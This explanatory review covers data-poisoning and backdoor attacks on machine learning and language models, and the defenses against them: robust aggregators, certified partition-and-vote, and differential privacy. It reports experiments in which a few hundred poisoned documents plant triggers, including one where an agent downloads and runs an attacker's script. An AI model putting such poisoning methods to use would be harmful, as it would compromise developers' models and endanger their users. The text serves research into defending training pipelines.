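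Choudhary and colleagues built the HiDRA attack to exploit this. They trained small image classifiers with 320,000 to 1.7 million parameters on data from 100 simulated workers, 20 of them malicious. In several cases, accuracy fell from over 80% to below 10%, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. Earlier attacks had lowered accuracy by less than 5%. The measured error closely matched the predicted error and rose in proportion to √d.

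Those figures are for an attacker who sees every honest gradient. When the attacker saw only its own workers' data, accuracy still fell by 86 percentage points on MNIST (handwritten digits) and 65 on Fashion-MNIST (clothing), but by only 26 on CIFAR10 (color photographs), compared with 62 under the fully informed attack. With a smaller share of malicious workers, 5 out of 100, the fully informed attack still lowered accuracy on Fashion-MNIST by 74 points.

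HiDRA also reached the theoretical limit, an error of order √η, when the vectors were short enough to need no chunks. Removing the chunks would therefore stop the error from growing with d but would not eliminate it.

### Is the computing bottleneck fundamental?

Choudhary and colleagues argue that strong aggregation can't avoid the bottleneck. Their theorem shows that, for a certain family of inputs, anyone with a strong aggregator can find the direction of greatest variance in little extra time. Strong aggregation is therefore about as hard as finding that direction, at least for those inputs. But with 1,000 gradients the direction isn't hard to find, so this doesn't create a bottleneck.

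All the variation among n gradients lies within the directions they span, so the most variable direction must be a weighted sum of the gradients themselves. To find the weights:

1. Subtract the average from every gradient.
2. Compute the inner product of every pair, which gives an n × n matrix and takes about n²d operations.
3. Find that matrix's top eigenvector, which takes about n³ operations. Its entries are the weights.

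The same entries are proportional to each gradient's distance from the center along the direction of greatest variance, which is all the filter needs. The server can reuse the matrix in later rounds after deleting the rows and columns of the discarded gradients and recentering the rest. For 1,000 gradients and d = 2^30, the inner products take about 10^15 operations, and even 400 rounds of the third step add only 4 × 10^11.

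This takes the same order of work as Krum, which also compares every pair of gradients. It also takes less work than the training itself. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, computing 1,000 gradients from 1,000 tokens each takes about six times as many operations. Filtering in chunks isn't necessary to fit within memory limits either. An inner product is a sum over coordinates, so each machine can compute its part from a slice of the gradients, and adding the parts gives the exact answer.

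Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge in footnotes that approximate methods take about n²d operations, but their argument relies on the d³ figure. They also set aside Cheng, Diakonikolas and Ge's method because it needs an optimization solver that nobody has made efficient for large d. That objection is fair, but Dong and colleagues had already avoided such solvers in 2019. HiDRA exposed a serious flaw in the chunked implementations, but strong aggregators need not share it.

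Memory remains a practical obstacle. Ordinary training adds gradients together as they arrive, but any rule that compares them must keep them separate. At two bytes per entry, 1,000 gradients with 2^30 entries each take up about 2 terabytes.

### RandEigen

In *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025) describe another method, RandEigen, which multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to get a much shorter vector. This roughly preserves the distances between points, so outliers should still stand out. The version of the filter that deletes points at random then runs on the short vectors. The server averages the full-length gradients whose short vectors remain.

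RandEigen also changes the filter's stopping rule. The older version uses a fixed variance threshold, which the server has to estimate from clean gradients and which an attacker can target. RandEigen stops when the largest variance no longer changes between rounds, when only a fraction 1 − 5η of the points remains, or after 2ηn rounds. This rule requires η but no estimate of the clean variance.

Lee and colleagues call RandEigen the first strong aggregator with a running time close to nd, although Dong and colleagues' method also runs in close to nd time. With the published settings and d = 2^30, RandEigen takes fewer operations than computing the inner products exactly only when a step averages more than about 2,000 gradients, and the experiments used 100 or fewer. For 1,000 gradients, projecting them to vectors of about 2,080 coordinates takes about 2 × 10^15 operations, twice as many as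 the exact inner products.

RandEigen's proof covers Byzantine fractions η below 1/12. It bounds the expected error by √20(2/η + 2) times the standard deviation in the most variable direction. This multiple is 116 at η = 1/12 and larger for smaller η. With 100 workers, 8 of them Byzantine, it is 121. MultiKrum's bound for the same case is a multiple of about 15, because 92 honest gradients can vary in at most 91 directions. So MultiKrum, the weak aggregator, has the tighter proved bound here, and RandEigen's becomes tighter only with several thousand workers.

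It did far better in experiments than its bound suggests. Lee and colleagues found it about 15 times faster than the older filter at d = 1,000 and over 300 times faster at about d = 9,000. On image classifiers with roughly 260,000 parameters, it took about 2.5 seconds per step, compared with 37 seconds for the chunked filter and under 0.01 seconds for the plain average. Without an attack, it lowered accuracy by at most about 2 percentage points.

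The largest model Lee and colleagues tested was BERT, a 2018 language model with 134 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as Qwen3-8B. They fine-tuned it for 20 steps with 20 workers, 4 of them malicious. Under HiDRA, its accuracy at judging whether a sentence was positive or negative was 93% with RandEigen, 44% with the chunked filter and 45% with the plain average. A backdoor attack that always succeeded against the plain average succeeded 7% of the time against RandEigen. In further tests, RandEigen's protection held up to η = 0.33, well beyond the range the proof covers.

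The comparison dropped the chunks and changed the stopping rule at the same time, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the improvement. Lee and colleagues note that HiDRA is tuned to the older filter's threshold, and they did not test an attack designed against RandEigen.

### Small errors over many steps

All of these guarantees limit the error in a single average. Training adds up thousands of updates, so errors in the same direction accumulate. If each step moves the model slightly in the attacker's chosen direction, 10,000 steps can move it 10,000 times as far, unless the honest gradients counteract this movement.

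Lee and colleagues recognize that an attack might achieve a malicious goal while barely biasing each update. They point to Drupe, an existing attack that makes poisoned examples statistically similar to clean ones in a model's embeddings, the vectors it uses to represent inputs. They write that defenses that limit the size of the bias would not stop an attacker who could do the same with gradients.

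## Whether more parameters give a data poisoner more power

Robust aggregators limit the error in one averaged gradient, but a data poisoner wants to control the finished model. Under a 2024 theorem, a poisoner can completely control some defended models once they have enough parameters. In a 2025 experiment, about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. A backdoor is a behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The two results concern different models and different kinds of harm.

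### Hoang's theorem

*The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) studies linear and logistic regression. Both multiply each feature of an input by a learned weight and add up the results, so they have one parameter per feature. Without a defense, a single poisoned example can control such a model at any size, because the example's gradient can cancel all the others at whatever weights the attacker prefers. Hoang therefore replaces the average gradient with either the geometric median or the clipped mean, which shortens every gradient above a set length before averaging.

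Suppose there are H honest and P poisoned examples, and the attacker picks any target weights. The theorem says that if

N ≥ 169H²/P²

then, with probability at least 1 − 2/N, some set of P poisoned examples makes the robust gradient zero at the target. If training ever reaches those weights, it stays there.

A large dimension N helps the attacker because random directions are then nearly perpendicular. In these models, an honest example's gradient points along its feature vector or directly against it, so only about 1/√N of the gradient's length lies in the direction the weights should move. The attacker can choose feature vectors that line up exactly with that direction, so one poisoned example can count for as much as √N honest ones. P poisoned examples should therefore start to outweigh H honest ones when P√N exceeds H, or equivalently when N exceeds H²/P².

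For the geometric median, the proof goes roughly as follows.

1. Every gradient pulls the geometric median toward itself with the same force, however long it is. If P gradients are exactly zero, the median stays at zero unless the rest pull with a combined force above P.
2. The attacker labels its examples as the target model would, which makes their gradients zero at the target. In linear regression it can draw the features from the honest distribution, so the features alone reveal nothing.
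3. After scaling to length 1, an honest gradient has an expected value no longer than 12/√N, since most of these gradients point in unhelpful directions.
4. With enough honest data, the sum is close to its expected value, and sampling error raises the limit only to about 13H/√N. This is at most P once N reaches 169H²/P².

The argument does not depend on the honest labels, so cleaner labels would not help. With 100 honest examples for each poisoned one, the threshold is 169 × 100², or about 1.7 million parameters. Hoang concludes that linear models above this size are "highly insecure" if they learn from web data.

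### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem also requires H to be at least 6,272 N ln N. At 1.7 million parameters, that means about 1.5 × 10^11 honest examples and 1.5 billion poisoned ones. Hoang gives a variant for scarcer data, which requires P ≥ 728√(H ln N) instead. The number of poisoned examples needed then grows only with the square root of H, so the share the attacker needs shrinks as the data grow. But with a million honest examples and 1.7 million parameters, the attacker needs 2.8 million poisoned ones. For honest examples to outnumber poisoned ones 100 to 1, there must still be about 76 billion honest examples.

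These huge numbers come from loose constants in the proof, so the theorem understates the danger within its own setting. For linear regression with N parameters and H honest examples, a direct calculation puts the combined pull of the honest gradients at about √(0.64H²/N + H). With a million honest examples and P = 10,000 poisoned ones, this drops below P at about 6,400 parameters.

However, the proof assumes that the honest features are isotropic, meaning their distribution looks the same in every direction, and real data rarely come close. It also covers only two aggregators, both weak, and Hoang leaves open whether strong aggregators such as the filter fail in the same way.

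The theorem also doesn't show that training would end up at the attacker's target. If the honest labels contain no noise, all honest gradients are zero at the true weights, so training can stop there too. Until training is close to the target, each poisoned example with ordinary-looking features has no more influence than an honest one, and there are far fewer of them. From a typical starting point, training would therefore probably move toward the true weights. Lining up the poisoned features would give the attacker more influence but also make the examples easier to spot.

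Hoang extends the result to neural networks only informally, with a threshold that grows in proportion to the number of possible labels. For a language model with Qwen3's vocabulary of 151,669 tokens, the threshold would be about 1.5 billion parameters at a ratio of 100, ignoring constant factors. Hoang expects the true threshold to be higher because neural networks' gradients are not isotropic, and notes that an attacker may be unable to produce every gradient they want.

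The theorem suggests using fewer parameters, and Hoang tested this with the trimmed mean and the coordinate-wise median. In simulations with 5,000 honest examples, the model used only the d most informative features. As d rose, the error fell and then climbed until the model was worse than an untrained one. The best d was smaller when there were more poisoned examples. With the trimmed mean, two poisoned examples among 5,002 were enough to badly damage linear regression. Tests on images of handwritten digits and clothing gave the same U-shaped error curve. In all of these experiments, the attacker sent a new malicious gradient at every step, which gives it more freedom than a fixed set of poisoned examples would.

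### The argument that large models cannot be secured

*On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022), which Hoang also co-authored, argues more broadly that a model trained on the public's data cannot be both highly accurate and secure.

The argument starts from three observations. First, vetted text is scarce, so developers rely on text from users nobody has checked. Second, the most accurate models memorize much of their training data, which takes a great many parameters. Third, honest users disagree. They will complete a sentence about the greatest tennis player of all time with different names, however much data each of them supplies. Because honest data varies in this way, an attacker's data can be hard to distinguish from it.

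The mathematics is about averages, but it also applies to learning. In the simplest learning problem, each user supplies one vector and the model minimizes the total squared distance to them, so the best model is the average. Any method that could secure every learning problem would therefore have to secure averages too. The proof holds for general-purpose methods, but training a language model on text could still be easier than the worst case.

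*On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* then proves that if f of n users are malicious and no honest vector is longer than Δ, no estimator of the honest vectors' average can guarantee a squared error below f²Δ²/(2(n − f)²). Suppose n − f vectors are at −Δ on a line and the other f are at +Δ. If the f vectors at +Δ are malicious, the honest average is −Δ. If they are honest and f of the others are malicious, the honest average is higher by 2fΔ/(n − f). The data are the same in both cases, so any estimator must be off by at least fΔ/(n − f) in one of them.

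Dimension does not appear in this theorem but enters through an assumption that Δ grows like √d, as the length of a random vector does. Under that assumption, a model with a trillion parameters and one malicious user in a thousand has a squared error of about a million. The vectors have a squared length of a trillion, so the error is 0.1% of their length, as it would be at any model size. An error that small still matters if the honest gradients nearly cancel and leave a very short average, which can happen when they are almost perpendicular, but the theorem doesn't show that they nearly cancel.

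El-Mhamdi and colleagues make a similar argument about differential privacy, which limits how much any one user's data can affect the model. For a fixed level of privacy, the squared error is at least of order dΔ²/n², ignoring logarithms. This bound does depend on d, the number of parameters. If Δ equals √d, the bound becomes d²/n², and they conclude that accuracy requires far more users than parameters. But relative to the squared length of the vectors, the bound is only d/n², which is below 1 for a trillion parameters once there are more than a million users.

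The paper also cites proofs that training can be secure when most users are honest and each has plenty of data from the same distribution. Its impossibility results therefore depend on differences between honest users, and adding parameters makes a model harder to secure only if those differences grow with model size. The claim that securing large models will always greatly reduce their accuracy is an extrapolation.

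### Backdoors from 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch without robust aggregation. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The team trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using compute efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. For each of these eight combinations of size and data amount, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data and trained a model with each of three random seeds.

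Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The attack counted as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and a perplexity of 50 means that each token is as hard to guess as a choice among 50 equally likely ones.

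With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest one. The backdoor also became effective at about the same point in training at every size, after the models had been trained on similar numbers of poisoned documents.

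The team also tested another kind of backdoor by resuming training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and teaching it to switch from English to German at a trigger. Across poisoned shares from 0.1% to 5%, the attack's success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The main exception was that packing many poisoned examples into one batch made each less effective, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behavior. Four fully poisoned batches gave a high success rate whether Pythia had already trained on 35,000 clean batches or 142,000.

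Fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model, gave similar results. The team taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. The team found the same pattern when it fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service.

The backdoors weakened when training continued on clean data. In Pythia, the attack's success rate fell slowly, and how slowly depended on how the team had mixed in the poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues also report that their pretraining backdoors did not persist through post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant.

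Hoang's formula would not have predicted the main result. At 13 billion parameters, the training data had about 619,000 clean tokens for each poisoned one, which puts the formula's threshold at 65 trillion parameters. The attack succeeded with 5,000 times fewer. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the models had no defense and making a model produce gibberish after one phrase is much easier than setting every weight.

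### Why a tolerated fraction is not enough

If the number of poisoned documents an attack needs stays constant, a defense that tolerates a fixed fraction of poisoned data gets weaker as the dataset grows. Suppose a developer can guarantee that at most 0.001% of the training tokens are poisoned. If the poisoned documents are as long as Souly and colleagues' were on average, the standard data for the 600-million-parameter model could contain about 71, too few for the attack. The data for the 13-billion-parameter model could contain about 1,550, six times as many as the attack needs. The 36 trillion tokens that Qwen3 trained on could contain more than 200,000.

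Robust aggregators tolerate corrupted fractions thousands of times larger than 0.00016%, but the small errors they let through can add up over many steps, perhaps enough to plant a backdoor. Some certificates avoid the problem by stating their guarantee as a number of poisoned examples.

An attacker could plausibly place 250 documents in a training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, simulated posting comments on web pages and then ran the pages through the filters of an open training set. About 3.4% of pages had comment sections, 72% of the comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters. The overall success rate is therefore 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. Graf and colleagues also found that having a language model rewrite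 the training text removed gibberish poison but left about two-thirds of the planted false claims.

### Separating model size from data size

In most of Souly and colleagues' runs, larger models also trained on more data, so two opposite effects could have canceled out. Clean data might dilute the poison, while larger models might learn more from each poisoned document. The runs with half and double the data separate these effects only at 600 million and 2 billion parameters. At those sizes, a fourfold change in clean data makes little difference. These runs also allow one rough comparison of model sizes, since the smaller model with double data trained on about 24 billion tokens and the larger one with half data trained on about 20 billion. There are no comparable runs for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models.

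Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then turned each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run an attacker's script when the user's request contained a certain kind of file path. After clean post-training, the agent did so at least once in 32 attempts on 13% of test prompts at the smallest size, 52% at the middle size and 93% at the largest. When the trigger was a rare string instead, the figures were 2%, 4% and 10.5%.

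In this experiment, more parameters helped the attacker. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models better retain a rarely seen association through later training. However, the smallest model was trained on 167 tokens per parameter and the largest on only 25, so some of the difference may come from that ratio.

Their backdoor was also much harder to plant than one that produces gibberish. With 2,500 poisoned documents, or about 500,000 tokens, the 4-billion-parameter agent responded to the rare string on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single run. Souly and colleagues got complete success with slightly fewer poisoned tokens. The figure of 250 documents therefore applies to one simple behavior. The way the documents were written also mattered. Ordinary prose that stated the rule gave the 93% result, while sample conversations that demonstrated it gave 3%.

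Graf and colleagues found the opposite, that larger models retained less of the poison's effect after instruction tuning. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters to prefer one company over a rival, using 40 tokens per parameter and a fixed share of poisoned tokens. Before post-training, the shift in preference was roughly the same at every size, even though the largest model had seen 20 times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest. For this kind of poison, the share of poisoned tokens seems to matter more than their number. One likely reason is that clean text also discusses the two companies and so competes with the poison, whereas it almost never contains a backdoor's trigger. After instruction tuning, the smallest model retained about 40% of the shift and the larger ones less than 15%.

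The two experiments differ in the behavior planted, the training data and the range of model sizes, and both used models far smaller than frontier models, so they don't settle which trend would hold at that scale.

In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured general damage instead of a targeted behavior. They corrupted a fraction η of the training tokens at random and recorded the rise in the model's perplexity on clean text. The rise was close to Cη^a, and both C and the exponent a increased with model size. Since a larger C increases the damage at every η and a larger a makes it fall faster as η shrinks, poisoning could harm larger models more at high poison rates and less at very low ones.

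### When the count is not enough

A fine-tuning experiment supports the view that the number of poisoned examples matters. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) reports 161 trials on a 4-billion-parameter model that varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. The poisoned examples were meant to make an agent take an extra malicious action when it saw a trigger. No trial with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up almost half of the data, and success became common at about 1,000. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the agent often misbehaved without the trigger, which made the backdoor easy to notice.

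However, the same number of poisoned examples can have very different effects. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) reports attack success rates from 3% to 80% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, depending only on which examples from a common pool carried the trigger. Most experiments choose these examples at random, so they may overestimate how many a careful attacker needs.

Adding clean data can even strengthen an attack. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed Qwen3-8B to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on only these poisoned lists never answered in German. A copy fine-tuned on the same lists plus 100,000 clean lists for other users answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the effect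 peaked at 59% when 30% of the lists were poisoned and disappeared when all of them were.

Clarke and colleagues explain that the name and the task always appear together in the poisoned lists, so the model cannot learn from those lists alone which of the two goes with German. The clean lists contain the task without the name, which identifies the name as the cue. The number of poisoned examples still matters. In a related test, cutting it from 600 to 100 while keeping the total number of examples the same almost eliminated the effect. A developer who checks a suspicious batch of data by training on it alone could wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

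Linear models like Hoang's may also leave out part of the reason networks are easy to poison. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) solve a single-neuron model exactly to find how strong a trigger must be when a fraction η of one class is poisoned. In a linear model, the required strength scales as η^(−1/2), so an attacker with 100 times fewer poisoned examples needs a trigger ten times as strong. If the neuron can also learn a feature that detects the trigger, the required strength scales as η^(−1/4), and the same attacker needs a trigger only about three times as strong. Feature learning gave attackers the same advantage in networks trained on three image datasets.

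This fits the near-constant number of poisoned examples but doesn't fully explain it. If the clean data grow 20-fold while the number of poisoned examples stays the same, the trigger must still become about twice as strong, but Souly and colleagues never changed theirs. The number of parameters does not appear separately in Seddik and Seddik's formulas. In their model, the attacker benefits from the network's ability to learn new features, so extra parameters would help the attacker only if they improve that ability.

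## Certificates that count poisoned training examples

Two methods guarantee robustness to a certain number of poisoned examples rather than a share of the data. The first trains many models on separate pieces of the data and combines their predictions by vote. The second, differential privacy, adds random noise during training. Neither guarantee includes the parameter count N, but both become less useful in ways that depend on model size.

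### Partition and vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, introduced the voting method for classifiers. It works as follows.

1. Compute a hash of each training example, which is a number that depends only on that example's content, and use it to assign the example to one of S shards.
2. Train one model on each shard, with the examples sorted and the random seeds fixed, so that the same shard always produces the same model.
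3. For each new input, let every model vote, and return the answer with the most votes.

Suppose an attacker inserts one example. Its hash assigns it to a single shard, and no other example moves because each hash depends only on its own example. The other S − 1 shards produce the same models, which cast the same votes. One insertion or deletion therefore changes at most one vote. Editing an example counts as a deletion plus an insertion, so it can change two votes.

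The proof assumes the worst case, in which one poisoned example gives the attacker complete control of the affected model. At worst, that model switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If the winner has V₁ votes and the runner-up V₂, then k poisoned examples cannot change the answer as long as 2k is less than V₁ − V₂. With 300 votes against 100, the certified count is 99. Hoang's argument that larger models are easier to control makes no difference here, because the proof already assumes the attacker fully controls every model trained on a poisoned shard.

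The developer can count the votes of models that may already be poisoned. If the training data differ from some clean version by at most k insertions and deletions, models trained on the clean version would have given the same answer. This guarantee also covers backdoors, so an input with a trigger gets the answer that unpoisoned models would have given it. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that this helps only if the trigger cannot fool unpoisoned models.

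The shards must not share anything the attacker can influence. Levine and Feizi had to correct a standard image-training program that rescaled every image using averages from the whole training set. A tokenizer or quality filter trained on a language model's whole corpus would cause the same problem.

### Results on images

The table gives Levine and Feizi's results on MNIST, CIFAR10 and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that are both classified correctly and proved stable. The last column gives the largest number of insertions or deletions at which certified accuracy is still at least 50%.

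| Dataset | Training images | Shards | Accuracy without attack | Certified count for half the test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR10 | 50,000 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR10 | 50,000 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR10 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 44.5% | none |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |

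The certified number of poisoned examples cannot exceed half the number of shards. Adding shards raises this ceiling but leaves each model with less training data. MNIST digits are easy enough that the majority vote of 3,000 models trained on about 20 images each is still accurate, although each model is right only half the time. On CIFAR10, going from 50 shards to 250 cuts the accuracy of a single model from 56% to 35%, and the certified number falls even though the ceiling rises from 25 to 125.

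Finite aggregation improves the bound by reusing examples. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, split CIFAR10 into 1,600 parts and trained 1,600 models, each on 32 of the parts. Each model trains on a fiftieth of the data and each example reaches a fiftieth of the models, as with 50 ordinary shards. However, an inserted example reaches a known set of 32 models, some of which were already voting against the winner, so the attacker gains less by controlling them. To bound the effect of k poisoned examples, the proof adds up the effects of the k most damaging sets. With 10 poisoned images, certified accuracy rose from 46.4% to 50.3%, but this required training 32 times as many models. With 20, it rose only from 19.4% to 19.9%.

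Another variant, bagging, trains each model on a random subset of the training data. Wang and colleagues report that bagging certified less than 40% of CIFAR10 test images against 10 poisoned images, with a 0.1% chance that a certificate is wrong.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes at least m clean examples to learn, no method can tolerate more than a constant multiple of n/m poisoned examples in a training set of n. Partition and vote reaches that limit when each shard holds just enough data for the most data-efficient learner available. If the conjecture is right, much larger certificates will require models that learn from less data.

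### What it would cost for a language model

Souly and colleagues' attack uses 250 documents. For a vote to tolerate that many, the winning answer must lead by 501 votes if ties might go against it, so even a unanimous vote needs at least 501 shards. The standard training set for their 13-billion-parameter model has 260 billion tokens, which leaves about 0.5 billion per shard. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a 26-million-parameter model, about a fifth the size of the smallest GPT-2 from 2019.

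The main drawback is that the 501 small models, voting together on the next word, are less capable than the one large model. Computing is less of a problem, because training all 501 takes about 1/500 as many operations as training the large model, and running them all takes about as many as running the large one.

Votes on the next word are also rarely unanimous, because several words are often reasonable. If the leading word gets 60% of the votes and the next gets 20%, tolerating 250 poisoned documents requires 1,253 shards, and each model shrinks to about 10 million parameters.

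More data helps if the number of poisoned documents stays fixed, but not if the attacker controls a fixed share of the documents. In the first case, splitting Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens into 501 shards leaves 72 billion per shard, enough for a model with 3.6 billion parameters. In the second, if the attacker controls 0.001% of documents, each shard can hold at most about 50,000 documents, however many there are in total. If each document has 1,700 tokens, the average length of Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents, a shard is enough for a model with about 4 million parameters.

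### Certificates for fine-tuning

Much smaller shards are enough if the models can learn most of what they need from data the attacker cannot change. Levine and Feizi showed this for an attacker who can change only labels, so every model could learn from all the unlabeled images and only the labels had to be split into shards. On CIFAR10 with 1,000 shards, this raised accuracy from 44.5% to 89% and certified half of the test images against 392 changed labels.

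Fine-tuning a language model is similar, with pretraining in place of the unlabeled images. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, split 50,000 examples of an agent calling software tools into 500 shards of 100. They fine-tuned a copy of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, an open model with a billion parameters, on each shard. In the median test case, an attacker would have to insert or delete at least 249 examples to make the agent call a different valid tool. The highest possible guarantee is about 250 examples, so nearly all the models chose the same tool in that case. But across the test cases, the ensemble chose the correct tool only 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning.

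Running the 500 models one after another on a single GPU took 150 seconds per response instead of 0.3. Fine-tuning only the last three layers let the models share the earlier layers, which made responses about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median count to 163.

Longer outputs are harder to certify because each token depends on the tokens before it. The models therefore vote on one token, add the winner to the text and vote again. A passage is certified against only as many poisoned examples as its least robust token is.

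Ghitu and Wicker tested this on preference tuning, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. They used 20 shards and models of 1, 2 and 4 billion parameters. Against one poisoned example, the first token was provably stable for 86–95% of prompts, and the provably stable stretch averaged about six tokens. Against nine poisoned examples, close to the ceiling of ten, the first token was provably stable for 46% of prompts with the 1-billion-parameter model, 10% with the 2-billion model and 23% with the 4-billion model. The models come from different families, so these figures don't isolate the effect of size.

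A developer may care more about whether the model could produce a particular harmful response than about whether any word could change. Preventing a particular response is easier, because the attacker must collect enough votes for one specific continuation. On average, the certificates ruled out the harmful response for 20–25 tokens against one poisoned example, and for 8 or 9 tokens against nine poisoned examples.

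The method can also help defend against attacks that poison far more data than its certificates cover. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data, a backdoor attack succeeded up to 49% of the time against a single model but less than 6% of the time against the ensemble.

All of these certificates take the pretrained model as given. The models trained on the shards all start from it, so a backdoor planted during pretraining could control every vote.

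### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, designed to protect the people whose data a model learns from, requires training to be random. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any property a trained model might have,

P(property, training on D) ≤ e^ε × P(property, training on D′) + δ.

The privacy loss ε sets the largest factor by which one record can change the probability that the trained model has a given property, and δ allows a tiny additional change. A property can be anything about the model, such as switching to gibberish after a certain phrase. The guarantee covers every behavior of a single model at once, whereas a vote certifies one answer at a time.

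The standard method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. Each training step has four parts.

1. Draw a random batch of examples.
2. Compute each example's gradient separately, and shorten any that is longer than a fixed length C.
3. Add up the shortened gradients, then add an independent, normally distributed random number with standard deviation σC to every coordinate.
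4. Divide by the batch size and update the parameters.

After step 2, one example can move the sum only along one direction, by at most C. The noise along that direction has standard deviation σC regardless of model size, so the privacy guarantee does not depend on the number of parameters, N.

Accuracy can depend on N because noise is added to every coordinate, which makes its total length about σC√N. The largest published example is VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters that Google pretrained entirely with DP-SGD. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report in *VaultGemma* that σ was 0.614 and the average batch had 517,989 sequences of 1,024 tokens. The noise added to the sum of each batch's gradients was therefore about 19,400C long, or 0.04C after dividing by the batch size.

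If each gradient is at most C long, their average is also at most C long, and usually much shorter. If the gradients were all perpendicular to each other, their average would be about 0.0014C long, and the noise would be 27 times longer. With a trillion parameters and the same batch size, the noise would be 1.2C long, longer than any possible average gradient.

### When the noise does little harm

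Long noise vectors are harmless if most of their length lies in directions that barely affect the model. *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2022) shows when this happens for convex problems, where every local minimum of the loss is also a global minimum. In the worst case, noise raises the final loss by an amount proportional to √(N log(1/δ))/(εn), where N is the number of parameters and n is the number of examples. If the gradients always lie within j fixed directions, j replaces N. With N = 10^9 and j = 100, the increase is about 3,200 times smaller.

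The penalty does not depend on N even when the gradients lie only approximately within a few directions. If the part of the gradient outside the best j directions shrinks at least as fast as j^(−c), for some c above 1/2, the penalty is proportional to (√log(1/δ)/(εn))^(2c/(1+2c)). DP-SGD achieves this and does not need the best directions as input.

Li and colleagues looked for this pattern while fine-tuning a small language model to judge whether film reviews were positive. They trained about 7 million of its parameters with ε = 8 and got about 90% accuracy, compared with 92% without privacy. When they restricted the gradients to the 100 strongest directions but still added noise to all 7 million coordinates, the model did just as well.

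This does not show that the theorem applies to language models, whose losses are not convex. The strength of the jth direction fell roughly as j^(−0.6). If that continued, what remains of the gradient after removing the top j directions would shrink only as about j^(−0.1), which is too slow for the theorem. Some of that remainder, however, is random variation between batches. Li and colleagues also note that accuracy usually drops a lot on problems with this many parameters, except in fine-tuning.

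Overcoming the noise in pretraining mainly requires larger batches. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) fitted formulas that relate compute, privacy and performance, and VaultGemma's developers extended them to choose its settings. By the figures above, VaultGemma processed about 53 trillion tokens, or four passes through its 13-trillion-token dataset. The same compute could train an ordinary model with about 50 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter.

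VaultGemma still performs roughly like GPT-2. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, it scored 11%, against 40% for Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of the same size. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured the factual accuracy of text the models wrote about science, and found 39.5% for VaultGemma, 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B and 39.1% for GPT-2. Gemma 3 also benefited from a newer training recipe, so privacy may not explain the whole gap.

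### From privacy to poisoning

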